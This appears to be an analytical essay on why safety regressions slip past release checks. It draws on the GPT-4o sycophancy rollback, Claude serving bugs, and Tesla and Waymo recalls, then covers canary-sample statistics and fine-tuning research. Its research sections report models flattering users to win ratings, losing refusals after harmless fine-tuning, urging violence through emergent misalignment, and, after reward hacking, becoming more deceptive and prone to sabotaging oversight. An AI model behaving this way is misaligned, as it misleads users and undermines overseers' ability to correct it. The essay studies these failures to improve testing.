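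The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that the model learns to raise during reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

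Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal accounts for 70% of the total reward, each of three changes cuts that share by 10 percentage points, and the model starts to flatter people once the share falls below half. The model still behaves well after any one change, which leaves the share at 60%, but all three together reduce it to 40%, and the model starts to flatter people.

This would explain why the separate tests looked good, but OpenAI also tested the combined model. It used four main kinds of check:

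- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. A model that encourages an upset person to quit their job would pass most such tests.
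- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The users seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent a lot of time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. An update trained partly to win approval should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers are better, so the tests were weak evidence for this update, even if they had worked well for earlier ones.

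OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released it, and later called this the wrong decision. The rest happened within a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and on Friday it completed it.
- Over the next two days, it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
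- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours.

Users therefore experienced the full effect for about three days and a weaker one for up to two more. The correction came faster than in most of the other cases, but the update had reached everyone by the second day. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

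A longer canary stage might not have helped much, because the small test group had already used the new version and liked it, and more ratings of the same kind would probably have shown the same thing. OpenAI first attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may like a flattering answer when they read it but regret acting on it a month later.

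OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said testers' impressions could be grounds for blocking one even when the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

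OpenAI's promise to listen to testers is sensible but hard to apply. An experienced tester can probably find something slightly off in most updates, so a company that blocked every update a tester doubted would release very few. The new tests for sycophancy are easier to enforce, but they will catch only that fault, which OpenAI already knows about.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's first case involved no new model. Between 5 August and mid-September 2025, three faults in the servers and their software made Claude's answers worse, and they overlapped. This table follows Anthropic's account:

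| Fault | Began | Models affected | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September and complete by 18 September |
| Out-of-place characters and errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Loss of the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

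The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others got none. Misrouting rarely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

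The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

#### How a repair exposed an older bug

The third fault is the most instructive for anyone who tests updates. To write an answer, Claude computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The server removes the very unlikely tokens, and Claude picks one of the rest at random according to their probabilities. To remove the unlikely tokens, the server has to find the most probable ones, and it spreads this calculation over several chips.

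In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when random sampling was turned off, and it added a workaround. The underlying cause was that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens as most probable.

In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed these differences in precision and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in which the server's fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

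Suppose Claude is about to finish the sentence "The capital of France is", and "Paris" has a probability of 97%. If the server loses that token, it has to choose among the tokens that share the remaining 3%. The answer will be wrong even though the model's weights are unchanged and it calculated the probabilities correctly.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. It also changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

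#### Why detection was slow

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys changes to canary groups first, but these checks missed the three faults. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and kept coming.

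Anthropic says the faults were hard to diagnose partly because privacy controls limited what its engineers could read. Its evaluations were also too noisy, and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, a damaged answer could still score well. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration without a single cause.

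Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints to its recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day a load balancing change made the routing error worse, but the company did not immediately connect the two. A shared, timestamped log of every change would have made the date easy to look up, though someone would still have had to suspect such a routine change.

Anthropic's public notices from the time show that the company learned the extent of the bugs gradually. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved, one of them the routing error. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the other bug. According to the later postmortem, Anthropic did not finish fixing the routing error on its own platform until 16 September, a week after the notice listed it as resolved.

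Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous evaluation addresses the routing error most directly, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that a customer's request went to a different one.

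### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, again with unchanged weights. Of its three changes, the one to the default reasoning effort had effects for 34 days, the one to the handling of old reasoning for 15 days, and the one to the system prompt for 4 days.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because with high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It explained the new default in the program. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. According to Anthropic, the checks had measured the trade-off between speed and intelligence reasonably well, but the company misjudged which of the two users would prefer.

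The second change was meant to save users the cost of reloading old reasoning after a long break. But the bug kept deleting this reasoning, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. The repeated deletions also prevented stored calculations from being reused, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, which tests rarely imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers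 took more than a week to find the cause.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it is one bug that the engineers already knew about, and the account gives no figure for how many false alarms such a reviewer raises.

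The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It was released together with a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a difference that day could have attributed it to the model.

Anthropic found the 3% drop in one evaluation by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and measuring the effect of each. A single drop of that size among many evaluations could be due to chance, and the postmortem gives no margin of error. But the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. The line saved only some words, so there was little reason to keep it while its effect was in doubt.

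As in 2025, each change affected a different share of users at a different time, and together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Besides the soak periods, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the prompt line by line. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have, instead of the one for testing new features. Internal use is a much better check when staff and customers have the same software.

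### Would the same checks have caught a safety regression?

Both Claude cases concern answer quality, and neither postmortem reports that Claude became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The cases are still useful evidence about how regressions are detected, because developers rely on many of the same checks to catch safety regressions.

Suppose the wrongly chosen servers in August 2025 had lacked a safety rule, and 1 in 1,000 of their answers was harmful as a result. When those servers handled 0.8% of requests, the fault would have made fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all answers harmful, so the average rate of harmful answers across the whole service would hardly have changed.

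Complaints would probably also have been less help in detecting a safety regression. People who ask for dangerous instructions and get them have no reason to report it, unlike programmers whose code stops working, and GPT-4o's users gave its flattery good ratings. Anthropic took weeks to confirm a fault in the Claude cases, even though customers did want to complain, and it might have taken much longer to confirm a safety regression.

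However, a developer can test safety without waiting for users, by sending thousands of forbidden requests to every type of server each day and counting the refusals. A missing rule might then be obvious within hours. Anthropic's planned evaluations of its live systems could detect a missing rule this way, but only if they test safety as well as quality.

### Tesla's withdrawal of Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, October 2021

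An older case shows how quickly a company can respond to an obvious fault. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 (Claims Journal, 2021) of the test software for its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, to the cars of customers with early access. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked hard for no reason.

The cause was a loss of communication between two computer chips, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla wrote. A parked car can monitor its surroundings while one chip sleeps to save power. After the update, the chips could lose contact when a car woke from this state. The neural networks that analyse video then ran less regularly than they should have. As a result, the system sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, and the emergency brakes came on.

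The recall report does not describe the tests that Tesla ran before the release. Once engineers knew what to look for, they could reproduce the fault every time, and they found its cause by Sunday evening. A test that involved waking a parked car and then driving it in traffic might therefore have caught the fault.

Tesla reacted within hours of the first reports. It cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or both. Engineers tested a corrected version through the night, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the original release. On Tuesday the company decided to issue a recall, which under American law can cover a fix sent over the air.

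The recall covered 11,728 cars (Tesla first counted 11,704). All of them had the corrected software or a newer version by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, roughly one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The quick response left some drivers less protected against collisions, because their cars had no automatic emergency braking from Sunday until the corrected version arrived. It was probably still the right choice, because a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind, and the driver could still brake. Switching off the emergency stop on a robot or a driverless car would be much harder to justify.

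Tesla also had two advantages that few developers of language models have. Each failure came with a chime, an on-screen message and a sudden jolt, so the customer could hardly miss it. The update also went only to the early-access group, which was in effect a rather large canary group. The only remedy in the report is the corrected software, and the report doesn't mention any changes to how Tesla tests or releases updates.

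### Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a much rarer fault that took much longer to fix. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus but then drove on too early.

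#### What changed

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After the update, a car waiting at a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of its way. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of public buses, school buses and other vehicles with priority, but it was not known to have caused this problem before the update. This explanation comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote.

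So the fault appeared in a part of the software that the update had not changed. The same was true of Claude's compiler bug, where fixing one step exposed an old error in another. Developers who test only the parts they changed will miss such faults.

The recall report doesn't describe the checks that the August release passed. Waymo deployed it widely only in mid-September, which left several weeks for a problem to show up. But most American schools close for the summer, so any road tests in June or July would have encountered few school buses. The fault was also too rare for a small canary group to catch. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it across the whole fleet over about seven weeks. At that rate, 1% of the cars would have received one citation in roughly a year.

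#### Who noticed, and how Waymo responded

The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour at a school bus and then passed it. Waymo says it found this through its own monitoring. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus while children were getting off, and the incident was reported in the news. These may be the same event, although the descriptions differ slightly.

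The news report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concludes that there had very likely been other cases, based on talks with Waymo and the about two million miles its cars were covering each week. The school district in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, was also collecting evidence.

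Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, a committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The latest of the 12 citations was on 14 November, three days before the last car received the correction. On 2 December the company, which knew of no collisions, decided to declare a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

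Waymo chose to correct the new software instead of returning to the version from before 20 August. The recall report does not explain why. The older version would have lacked the other improvements of the previous two months, some of which may have mattered for safety. Waymo's choice left the fault in cars on the road for another two and a half weeks after the company decided to fix it.

The Austin school district had also asked Waymo to stop driving at the hours when children travel to and from school, a faster remedy that needed no new software. NHTSA asked the company in an email on 24 November whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still making the same request in January, which suggests that the cars had kept running at those hours.

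#### Did the correction work?

By late November, the Austin district had documented 19 incidents. Five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout began that day and took almost two weeks, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. If so, the letter was premature, and those incidents are not evidence that the correction failed.

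Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district had counted 23 incidents by late January 2026, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district said violations had continued after the December recall. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine incidents since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before 20 August, the August release can't have caused them, and there must have been at least one other problem.

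In one incident from this period, on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children, and stopped. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, whose staff advise the cars from a distance. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

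Here the software had correctly stopped the car, and a person then made the wrong decision, which no correction to the prediction method could have prevented. If remote employees can overrule the car, or decide for it when its software is uncertain, the developer has to test them as part of the system before a release. In December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance and to give the exact software version in each car at the time of each incident.

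Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's claim to do better than people may well be true, but that would not show that the correction worked. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on the light patterns of school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the fault. NHTSA states that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car was supposed to have the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

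NHTSA's figure is strong evidence that the problem continued after the correction, but weaker evidence that the correction had no effect. This is because the period after 17 November was much longer than the two months or so before it in which the faulty release was in wide use, and by then schools, reporters and two federal agencies were watching for incidents. In Austin the count rose by only four between late November and late January, though that period included the winter holidays. To determine whether the correction helped, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per thousand encounters with a stopped bus, before and after the correction. In December it asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

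Waymo's statement has a similar weakness. Incidents could still have happened in a period without citations, because a citation requires somebody to see the car, report it and persuade the police to act.

### The five cases side by side

The times below run from the first release of the faulty change until the developer had reversed or corrected it. Waymo's time covers only the fault described in the recall.

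| Case | What changed | Checks that missed the fault | Who noticed | How long it lasted | How the developer reversed it | What the developer changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | New training that combined several changes | Offline and safety evaluations, A/B tests | OpenAI, from user feedback and internal signals; some testers had doubts before release | About 5 days | New system prompt, then rollback | Tests for sycophancy; behaviour can block a release |
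| Claude, 2025 | Routing, server settings and the code that picks words | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, canary groups | Users | About 6 weeks for the longest fault | Corrected routing, two rollbacks | More sensitive evaluations, also on live systems |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Default effort, handling of old reasoning, system prompt | Code reviews, automated tests, evaluations, internal use | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days | Two reversals and one bug fix | Broader tests of prompts, soak periods, staff on the public version |
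| Tesla, 2021 | Software that affected communication between two chips | Not published | Customers | About a day and a half until the fix began, under 3 weeks for all cars | Cancellation, features switched off, earlier version, then a fix | Corrected software only |
| Waymo, 2025 | Method for predicting other road users | Not published | Waymo's monitoring, the press, a school district | About 3 months | Correction installed in stages | Other improvements around school buses; talks with the district about data |

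## Why can a safety regression show only in aggregate behaviour?

People noticed each of those five faults because particular answers or manoeuvres looked wrong. An aggregate regression may never be noticeable in this way, because the old version could have produced any of the new version's responses. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats each response of a language model as one random draw from a distribution of possible responses. An update changes that distribution, and a single response is weak evidence of how it has changed.

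### Forms of aggregate regression

An update can make a rare harm more frequent. Suppose the hosted assistant gives 1 harmful response per 10,000, and an update raises this to 2. A single harmful response doesn't show that the rate has risen, since the old version gave them too, so the operator has to compare how often each version gives them. A canary group can reveal the rise if it produces enough responses.

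An update can also shift every response slightly. Suppose the robots stop 100 centimetres from a person on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and version 13 stops 2 centimetres closer. Nobody watching a single stop would notice. But if the distances follow a bell curve, the share of stops closer than 50 centimetres rises from 0.62% to 0.82%, about a third more. A canary group can reveal this quickly, because every stop adds to the evidence. About 1,600 stops from each version are enough to detect the shift, and 100 robots might make that many in a day. This works only if the operator measures the behaviour that shifted. GPT-4o's flattery was a shift of this kind, but OpenAI's A/B tests measured whether users liked the new version, not how much it flattered them.

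The average failure rate can improve while one group's gets worse. Suppose 8,000 newer robots halve their failures to stop, from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000 decisions, but the failures of 2,000 older robots with the 4-bit model double from 1 to 2. The fleet-wide rate falls from 1 to 0.8, although people who work beside the older robots are in twice as much danger. The operator can detect this in a canary group only by analysing the older robots separately and including enough of them. A proportional group of 100 includes 20 older robots, which need 120 days to make as many decisions as 100 robots make in 24.

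Some harm builds up over long use. A lonely person who talks to the assistant every evening may get kind replies that each make it a little easier to stay at home. After two months they may have stopped seeing their friends, though no single reply was clearly wrong. A two-week canary stage would end too early to reveal this. The operator could detect it only by keeping people on one version for months and finding out how they were doing, which ratings of single answers don't measure.

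Many copies can also fail together. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of freezing on any day. If the robots freeze independently, about 10 of the 10,000 freeze each day, and staff move them out of the way. But identical copies make the same mistake when they get the same input. If the cause is, say, a rare date that the software can't handle, no robots freeze on most days, but about once in three years all 10,000 freeze at once, some in front of fire exits. The average rate is the same in both cases. A canary group that runs for 24 days has only about a 2% chance of including the bad day. It catches a shared fault reliably only when the trigger is already present, as it was in CrowdStrike's update.

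Finally, copies can affect one another. Suppose version 13 always lets other robots go first. This works when it meets version 12, but two version 13 robots in a narrow aisle wait for each other forever. If the operator updates a random 1% of the robots, only about 1 in 10,000 meetings is between two updated ones. This rises to 1 in 100 at 10% and 1 in 4 at 50%. The operator can find the fault much earlier by updating every robot in one warehouse, although one warehouse is less representative of the fleet than a random sample.

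### How many responses does it take to detect a rare harm?

Suppose again that harmful responses rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, and that the operator compares equally large groups on the old and new versions. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0001 and 0.0002. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. The first factor comes to 7.84, the bracket to 0.0003 and the squared difference to 0.00000001, so n is about 235,000.

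A simple count confirms this. In 235,000 responses, the old version should give about 24 harmful ones and the new version about 47. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference is roughly the square root of their sum, or 8.4. The expected difference of 23.5 is therefore 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard deviations.

Large changes in common behaviour take far less data to detect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an AI agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the formula above gives about 200 runs of each version, which is the same order of magnitude. A developer used to tests of this size could easily underestimate how many runs it takes to detect a change in a rare harm.

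#### When a classifier does the counting

Few operators can have people read 235,000 responses from each version. They use a classifier, a program that flags responses that look harmful. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). For a true rate p, the share of flagged responses is:

0.9 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

This gives 1.0089% for the old version and 1.0178% for the new one. Using these rates in the formula raises n to about 19.9 million, because the classifier flags about 100 harmless responses in every 10,000 from either version, and doubling the harm adds less than one flag.

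The table applies this to a 1% canary group with a control group of the same size. Each group produces 1 million responses a day for the hosted assistant and 10,000 decisions a day for the robots.

| How the operator finds harm | Needed from each version | Hosted assistant | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 235,000 | Under 6 hours | 24 days |
| Classifier alone | 19.9 million | 20 days | Over 5 years |
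| Classifier, then people check every flag | 262,000 | Just over 6 hours | 26 days |

The last row assumes that the reviewers correctly discard all the false alarms. To do so, they would have to read about 2,600 flagged responses from each version, which is a lot of work but possible, though privacy rules may prevent them from reading the responses.

If every harmful response is detected, either fleet causes about 24 extra harmful responses in the canary group before the test is likely to detect the rise. That may be acceptable for a chatbot. But if each harmful response is a robot's failure to stop for a person, the operator can't responsibly wait for that many and has to investigate each failure as it occurs.

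Collecting more data doesn't help if the classifier's error rates differ between the two versions. If version 13's new writing style raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.01%, the number of flags rises slightly more than it would if the harm had doubled. A worse error occurs when the new version words its harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognise, because the classifier's sensitivity then falls and hides a real increase in harm. The operator should therefore measure the classifier's errors on each version separately.

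#### When no harm has occurred

If a canary group produces n responses and none are harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because, at a true rate of p, the chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean decisions, the rate could therefore still be 3 per 10,000, three times that of the old version in the example. The robots' release gate required 50,000 decisions without missing a person. Passing it rules out rates above 6 per 100,000, but the fleet could still have 60 failures a day. To show that the fleet would have fewer than one failure a day, the canary group would need 3 million clean decisions, which would take 300 days. If the operator notices only 90% of failures, the bound rises to 3.3/n.

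Bhardwaj's software can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive" for tests like these. Most canary stages in which no rare harm appears should probably be marked inconclusive. The operator may still continue the rollout, but then knows that it is accepting a risk.

#### When responses are not independent

These figures all assume that responses are independent, but one persistent user can account for many harmful answers. To correct for this, the operator multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per user and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same user. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The hosted assistant then needs about 459,000 responses per version, from about 23,000 users, and the wait grows from under 6 hours to 11.

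For the robots, the correction can be much larger. Suppose one robot in 100 works in a dim corner, and all the failures happen there. The correlation is then about 0.01. Every extra day adds decisions by the same 100 robots, so the evidence never exceeds that from 100/0.01 = 10,000 independent decisions. However long the operator waits, it would need about 2,400 robots in each group to reach the equivalent of 235,000.

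Customers who test a hosted model through its API have less information. These customers can't verify that repeated responses are statistically independent, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge.

### Why can a narrow update change unrelated behaviour?

An update can change behaviour it was not meant to change, because a model uses the same weights for many tasks and training on one can alter the others. This gives operators much more to check. Combining reward signals adds to the problem, because each signal scores the model's answers without specifying how the model should achieve the score. The changes to GPT-4o seem to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Experiments on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, have found larger side effects.

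#### Safety lost through harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The share of responses with the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a small Llama 2 model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo rate stayed at about 20% or more.

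The loss was uneven across categories. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning seemed more vulnerable than the others in both models and with every harmless dataset. A release gate based on the average could therefore pass a model that had become much worse at refusing to write malware.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of newer models on only 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 6% to 75% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). For versions with extra safety training, it rose from 0% to between 60% and 86%.

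Llama also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, so an ordinary quality check would probably have stopped that update. Qwen lost less than 5 points, which a developer might have accepted in exchange for better results on the new task.

The training method made a large difference. With LoRA adapters trained on 100 examples, the two standard models reached 2% and 5%. With 5,000 examples, Qwen reached only 9%, but Llama reached 45%. Small adapters were therefore safer in these tests, but not safe enough to skip the check.

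Guo and colleagues argue that training on harmless examples leaves a model's ability to recognise harmful requests intact but disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into refusal. When they replaced the final layer's activity in a damaged Llama model with that of the undamaged one for the same request, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Their explanation also fits how easily they repaired the models. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to reduce compliance with harmful requests to 0%. The two models they tested are small, so the findings may not hold for the largest ones.

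#### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

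In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, many times each. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the effect after training models on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and people who check training data are more likely to miss subtle errors. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. In a more realistic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on real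 coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found patterns of activity that resemble characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening the toxic persona pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models. By this explanation, wrong car advice teaches the model to act like someone who would give it. Other researchers favour different explanations, and the question remains open.

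The size of the effect depends heavily on the model being updated. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items on the same topic as the training. They measured each change as a fraction of the largest possible worsening, so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Neither extreme is entirely reliable, because Ministral also became less capable, which can look like misbehaviour, and the adapters may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to change it much. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

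The same experiment shows how a single score can hide a regression. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, yet discrimination worsened by 0.18. Of the pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two updates with the same score may therefore need different fixes.

Some later results make the phenomenon look less alarming, or at least less well understood:

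- Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences. By the usual test, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. A rate of that size is therefore weak evidence that malicious training data caused it.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that web documents written by people, with stories about villains and domination, did not reliably cause the effect. Artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.
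- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a Qwen model but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. The model had seemed to recover after about 40 good examples. This rapid recovery largely disappeared once the good answers were about as long as the bad ones.

The last result casts some doubt on repairs that use few examples. Wang and colleagues had used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. A developer should retest a repaired model as thoroughly as a new one.

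The dispute over causes matters less to an operator than to a researcher. If 6% of a new version's answers to ordinary questions are harmful, the operator should withhold that version, whether the cause is a toxic persona, weakened safeguards or lost ability.

### Can developers test for severe harms directly before release?

Developers can also test an update before release by sending it forbidden requests, which could also expose a missing safety rule on a live server. Suppose 1 in 100 of the assistant's requests is dangerous, and the old version helps with 1% of these while the new version helps with 2%. This produces the same rise from 1 to 2 harmful responses per 10,000. Detecting it takes about 235,000 responses from each version in ordinary use, but only about 2,300 if the developer sends only dangerous requests. The developer can send these in an afternoon, before any customer has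 the update.

This reply covers much of what a developer should worry about most. A loss of safety as large as the ones Guo and colleagues measured would be obvious after a few dozen requests. A robot maker can likewise stage thousands of encounters with dummies instead of waiting for people to step into the robots' path. But a test can catch a regression only if someone thinks to include the situation in which the model misbehaves.

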